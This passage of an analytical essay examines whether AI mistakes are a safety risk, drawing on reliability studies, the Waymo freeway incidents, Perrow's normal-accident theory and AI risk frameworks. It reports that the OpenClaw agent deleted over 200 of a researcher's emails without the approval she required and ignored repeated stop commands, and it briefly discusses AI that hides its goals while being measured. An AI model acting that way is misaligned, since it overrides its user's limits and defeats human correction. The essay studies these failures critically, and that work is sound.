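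RobertM also thought the results on size supported the opposite conclusion, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. RobertM saw no reason to model misalignment on a small network that consistently misses its target because it lacks the ability to reach it.

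Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, but a capability failure can also be consistent. A server agent that always takes a certain file name to mean an old copy will delete the live database whenever the database has that name. Its error-incoherence is zero, even though it fails only because it lacks knowledge. So the study can't measure how many of a model's errors are capability failures.

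The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could change from one moment to the next would move it steadily towards a fixed goal. RobertM replies in a post that only a tiny fraction would produce grammatical English either, and language models write it because developers train them to. Developers are now trying very hard to train models to stay coherent through long tasks.

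A reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across attempts and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of a superintelligence. The blog post now describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the result about longer tasks the most robust finding. It still includes the recommendation about reward hacking.

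David Johnston, a commenter, defended part of the argument. He reasoned that a very capable planner with the wrong goal would probably fail in the same direction each time, so scattered failures count a little against the idea that an AI is such a planner. He thought the study provided "extremely weak evidence" that far more advanced systems would get confused rather than scheme. RobertM replied that an AI hiding its goals could also look friendly and inconsistent while people were measuring it.

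"Extremely weak" seems about right for superintelligence. The finding about longer tasks is more useful for present agents. A company that tests an agent once on a long job learns little about how the same agent will do on the same job next time.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed the idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about much more than how often a system works. They divided it into four dimensions and devised twelve measurements:

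- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool breaks or the data arrives in a different format.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks the rules of its task, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

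The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

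Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each request, worked with tools that failed 20 per cent of the time, and rated its own confidence when it finished.

The measure of consistent results shows how the scoring works. If an agent succeeds in a proportion s of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2s − 1)².

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36, and three give only 0.04.

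Accuracy rose a lot over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on customer service tasks, which are more structured, and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

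Recent models estimated their overall chance of success much better than earlier ones and broke far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had deliberately worked on both. On GAIA, however, recent models were no better at identifying which individual answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

RobertM's warning about shares and amounts applies here too, because a reliability score can stay nearly flat while failures drop sharply. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half, while another succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every task. The first scores 1 for consistency but fails half the time, while the second scores 0.64 and fails a tenth of the time. Most companies would prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measurements to be independent of accuracy because two agents with the same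 accuracy can fail very differently, one on a predictable set of tasks and the other at random.

The flat score matters more when nobody checks the work. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it always gets right, but it can't do this with the second, which might fail at any task. The study used two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about a whole industry. A different software set-up around the models might also have produced different results. But together with METR's figures, the study suggests that agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable at them.

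### Whether models admit what they don't know

A model that doesn't know an answer can still avoid an error by admitting it. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another knows only 40 and guesses wrongly on 5 per cent of the rest. The more knowledgeable model gives 20 wrong answers, and the other gives three.

More capable models don't necessarily guess less. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini made things up more often than an earlier model. To decline to answer at the right moments, a model has to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and this skill had not improved on GAIA.

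Developers have good reason to make models more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including made-up answers and the effort of checking for them. But a model that avoids made-up answers by often declining to answer may be harder to sell.

A model that knows more will have to guess on fewer questions. But people will also ask better models harder questions, and a model that guesses at half of what it doesn't know will keep making confident errors at the edge of its knowledge, where users are least able to catch them.

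### Errors too rare to measure

These averages don't show whether the worst errors are becoming rarer. METR reports horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success but not at 99 per cent, because measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are similar to each other. This is a reasonable guess about ordinary failures, but it is less convincing for rare ones with their own causes, such as the blind spot in KataGo that successive defences failed to remove.

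Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were uncommon. The most frequent problem was a wrong charge or refund. These results are encouraging, but 26 tasks with five attempts each are too few to rule out rare disasters. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous error on each attempt would still have about a 27 per cent chance of completing all 130 attempts without making one.

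For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Even a much lower standard would be hard to verify for an AI agent by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that the server agent deletes a live database less than once in a million jobs, testers would have to watch it complete about three million realistic jobs without a deletion. They would also have to start again whenever the company switched to a new model.

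## How much harm AI mistakes do, and whether ordinary safety practice contains them

Even if testing can't rule out a rare deletion by an AI agent, a company can limit the damage by keeping backups, giving the agent one server before giving it fifty, and having somebody watch the first runs. Shah and colleagues rely on practices like these when they call severe harm from mistakes relatively implausible. Their bar for severe harm is very high, and no publicly known AI mistake has come close to it. That may be because the precautions worked, or only because so little was at stake.

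### What the precautions assume

Testing and staged release catch a failure only if somebody foresees it or it happens to occur during the trial. A trial on one of 50 servers helps predict what will happen on the other 49 only if they are similar.

Tests also go out of date. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that organisations check a system once and then assume it stays reliable, although every update may change it. The system's outputs can drift from the facts while staying consistent with one another, so it keeps passing checks. Hägele and colleagues inferred a future of "industrial accidents" from inconsistent errors, but Kinne rejects that inference because of this drift.

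Kinne, who founded a firm that has a method for detecting drift, cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices that had not gone through clinical trials were recalled disproportionately often. This suggests that the approval process missed faults, but it is weak evidence of drift, because a fault that appears so soon was probably there from the start.

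Precautions work best when errors in different places are independent. Suppose each of N agents has a chance p of making a mistake in some situation, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The average number of mistakes is N × p whatever the correlation, but the typical distance from that average is

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]).

For 1,000 agents with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake each, this gives:

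| Correlation between agents | Average number of mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

If the agents' mistakes are uncorrelated, 100 at once practically never happen, whereas if they are perfectly correlated, there are usually none, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 agents go wrong together. Mistakes by a thousand human administrators are probably close to uncorrelated (the top of the table), while mistakes by a thousand copies of one model may be much closer to perfectly correlated (the bottom).

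Ordinary safety practice also depends on someone having time to intervene. A person who starts deleting the wrong folder may notice after a few files, but an AI agent can delete the whole folder before anyone reads its first message.

### The agent that deleted a safety researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It deleted more than 200 emails without asking. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

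The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a less important test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. But her real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a process called *context compaction*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that during compaction the agent lost the instruction to seek approval. If she is right, more weeks of testing on the small inbox probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

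The cause is only partly known. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. She hadn't worked out whether she had missed any. An engineer could test her main explanation by repeating the job on a copy of the inbox and restoring the approval instruction just before the agent deletes anything. If the agent then waits for approval, the lost instruction was probably the cause.

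On Yue's account, this was a capability failure, because the agent lost track of a rule it had been given. But according to the incident database, it also ignored repeated commands to stop. The argument that mistakes are mild depends on mistaken agents accepting correction, and this one didn't, although nothing suggests that it was trying to preserve a goal of its own.

The harm was small, though its exact size is uncertain because the database describes the deletions only as attempted. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). But it was an easy mistake to make, because she had done roughly what advocates of staged release recommend.

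She managed to interrupt the agent, but in the PocketOS case and the reset of a website's 22 database tables, nobody stepped in before the deletion was complete. The harm in those two cases was limited because people could restore most or all of the data.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has had a more serious problem with road construction. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the problem began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

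On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Around the same time, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were setting up a blockade. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the state's motor vehicle department noted that the Route 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its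 other markets.

Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

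The July recall report leaves the field for the cause blank, and its description of the defect gives two possibilities. Waymo's cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a capability failure. Or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. That looks more like a badly weighted objective, because a car could detect the cones and still rate driving between them as the safer choice. Better perception would fix the first problem but not the second. The description joins the two with "and/or", so the cars may have had both problems.

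Ordinary precautions often assume that developers can fix foreseeable problems and that errors are independent, and these incidents contradict both assumptions. Road construction is a very foreseeable hazard, and some of these closures were planned in advance, yet the errors returned after two rounds of fixes. Seven cars also made a similar mistake on the same day, and Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect.

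The June software update partly addressed the need for time to step in by making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. These changes are sensible because they don't depend on the car being certain about where it is.

Waymo told ABC News that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The restrictions that followed probably prevented further incursions, but they don't explain why the cars already inside the closures hit nobody. The incidents described here include 16 entries into construction zones. Even if none of these entries hurt anyone, the chance of injury per entry could still be as high as 17 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

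### Waymo's overall injury record

Despite these errors, Waymo's general safety record is very good. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

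Independent researchers found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After the researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a human driver to report, Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

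A system can make mistakes that look absurd to a human driver and still prevent many injuries. Replacing Waymo's cars with average human drivers because of the construction incidents would probably increase total harm on the roads.

But these incidents happened on freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out, so the 82 per cent figure can't show whether its cars are safer than people there. An average is also a poor measure of the risk from a rare failure that affects many cars at once. For other companies, even the average is unknown, because they have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS warns that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

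### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to produce accidents that nobody planned for, even when their parts and operators are reasonably good. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light led operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

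Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely:

- **Complex interactions.** Parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't intend and operators can't easily see.
- **Tight coupling.** One event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop the process or try something else.

Perrow called accidents "normal" when they follow from how a system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one can also interact with the rest of the system.

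A company that uses several agents could build a system like this by accident. Suppose the clean-up agent moves a database to cheaper storage, which is reversible. The backup program doesn't find the database in its usual place, so it deletes the backup copy to make the two match. A monitoring agent then detects that the website has no database, creates an empty one, and frees the storage that appears unused. Each program did what its designers intended, and testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

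The theory fits some uses of AI better than others. When a chatbot drafts a letter that someone reads before sending, the process is simple and there is plenty of slack. A single robotaxi has to react within seconds, but its mistakes mostly affect the people near it. Research done by AI is complex but usually loosely coupled, so the danger is more an error that stays hidden for a long time than a rapid chain of events. The theory fits automated trading, power grids and large groups of agents that act on one another's output much better.

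Financial markets have already had an accident of roughly this kind, though with much simpler software. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss. A five-second pause in trading of one important contract helped stop the fall, so even a few seconds of slack can be useful.

Critics of Perrow point to organisations that run complex and tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credit constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because it is hard to measure how complex or tightly coupled a system is before it fails. Still, the precautions these organisations rely on are unusually expensive, and a company that adopts agents to save time and labour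 may not want to pay for them.

### How official lists of AI risks treat mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that draws on more than 100 experts, counts unreliability among the risks of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide those risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions, they cover both "reliability challenges" and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They list five kinds of reliability problem:

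| Problem | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Citing a court precedent or a discount for bereaved passengers that doesn't exist |
| Basic reasoning failure | Getting a calculation wrong |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | Misclassifying an image because the lighting has changed |
| Tool use failure | Sending a user's private image to an outside tool, or failing to keep something in working memory |
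| Multi-agent failure | Mismanaging a shared resource because individual incentives conflict with the common good |

Most of these are capability failures, and the loss of Yue's instruction would fit under working memory. The last example is less clear, because agents that use up a shared resource may be pursuing their own goals competently.

Some of the harm has been serious for the people involved. Bengio and colleagues mention medical misdiagnoses and financial losses, and cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. They conclude that AI systems have generally become more reliable, but leading agents are still unreliable enough to pose risks and limit their use in many settings. They also conclude that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical uses require.

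That judgement dates from February 2026, when agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks of about half an hour. Agents have since become much more capable, so the report's examples of what they can't do are out of date. Its point about guarantees is less dated, because success on longer tasks doesn't show that rare failures are under control.

Bengio and colleagues also question the assumptions behind ordinary precautions. Developers often can't anticipate how a model will fail, and some problems appear only in real use. Agents built on the same model may fail together, and people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of such joint failures in actual use. They discuss outcomes as extreme as human extinction under loss of control, not reliability, so their list supports treating mistakes as a safety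 problem without showing that mistakes could be catastrophic.

The leading companies' frontier safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models, are narrower. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. None of these versions had a separate category for unintentional mistakes.

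The companies also test their products for accuracy and publish some of the results, but the frameworks are badly suited to handling mistakes. They generally require stronger safeguards once a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A mistake comes from something a model can't do reliably, so it may never trigger such a threshold. A framework for mistakes would need to set requirements according to where a company uses a model and how much damage one wrong action could do.

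Bengio and colleagues assess loss of control by considering how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same three factors would help predict the damage from an honest error.

### What small failures show about large ones

None of the incidents above comes close to a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yue lost some email, and Waymo reported no injuries from the incidents that led to its ban. Even many similar incidents would not add up to a global disaster.

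Nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster by counting small AI failures such as deleted inboxes. In 1931, the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If AI failures followed a fixed ratio like this, counting the small ones would help to predict catastrophes. But large accidents often have different causes from small ones. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

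There is also no reliable count of how often agents succeed. Journalists tend to report striking failures, and nobody publishes the number of routine tasks, such as tidying an inbox, that agents complete without trouble. Without that number, a few news stories aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for office agents, as Waymo's mileage makes possible for its cars.

The incidents do support a more limited conclusion about how precautions fail. An agent can behave well in a small trial, then lose a crucial instruction in a larger job. A company can correct an error twice and still see it return, and many copies of one system can make the same mistake on the same day. These failures can also happen when the stakes are high, and they could do far more damage if a hospital or a power company gave similar systems the same freedom to act without stronger safeguards.

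Hospitals and power companies normally have stronger safeguards, which is the best reason to accept Shah and colleagues' conclusion about present systems. But the absence of disasters so far is weak support for giving AI more control. Suppose AI ran 100 power grids for a year without a disaster. Even if the grids failed independently, that record would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a 3 per cent chance of disaster per grid each year. If the same model ran all the grids, the record would be even weaker evidence.
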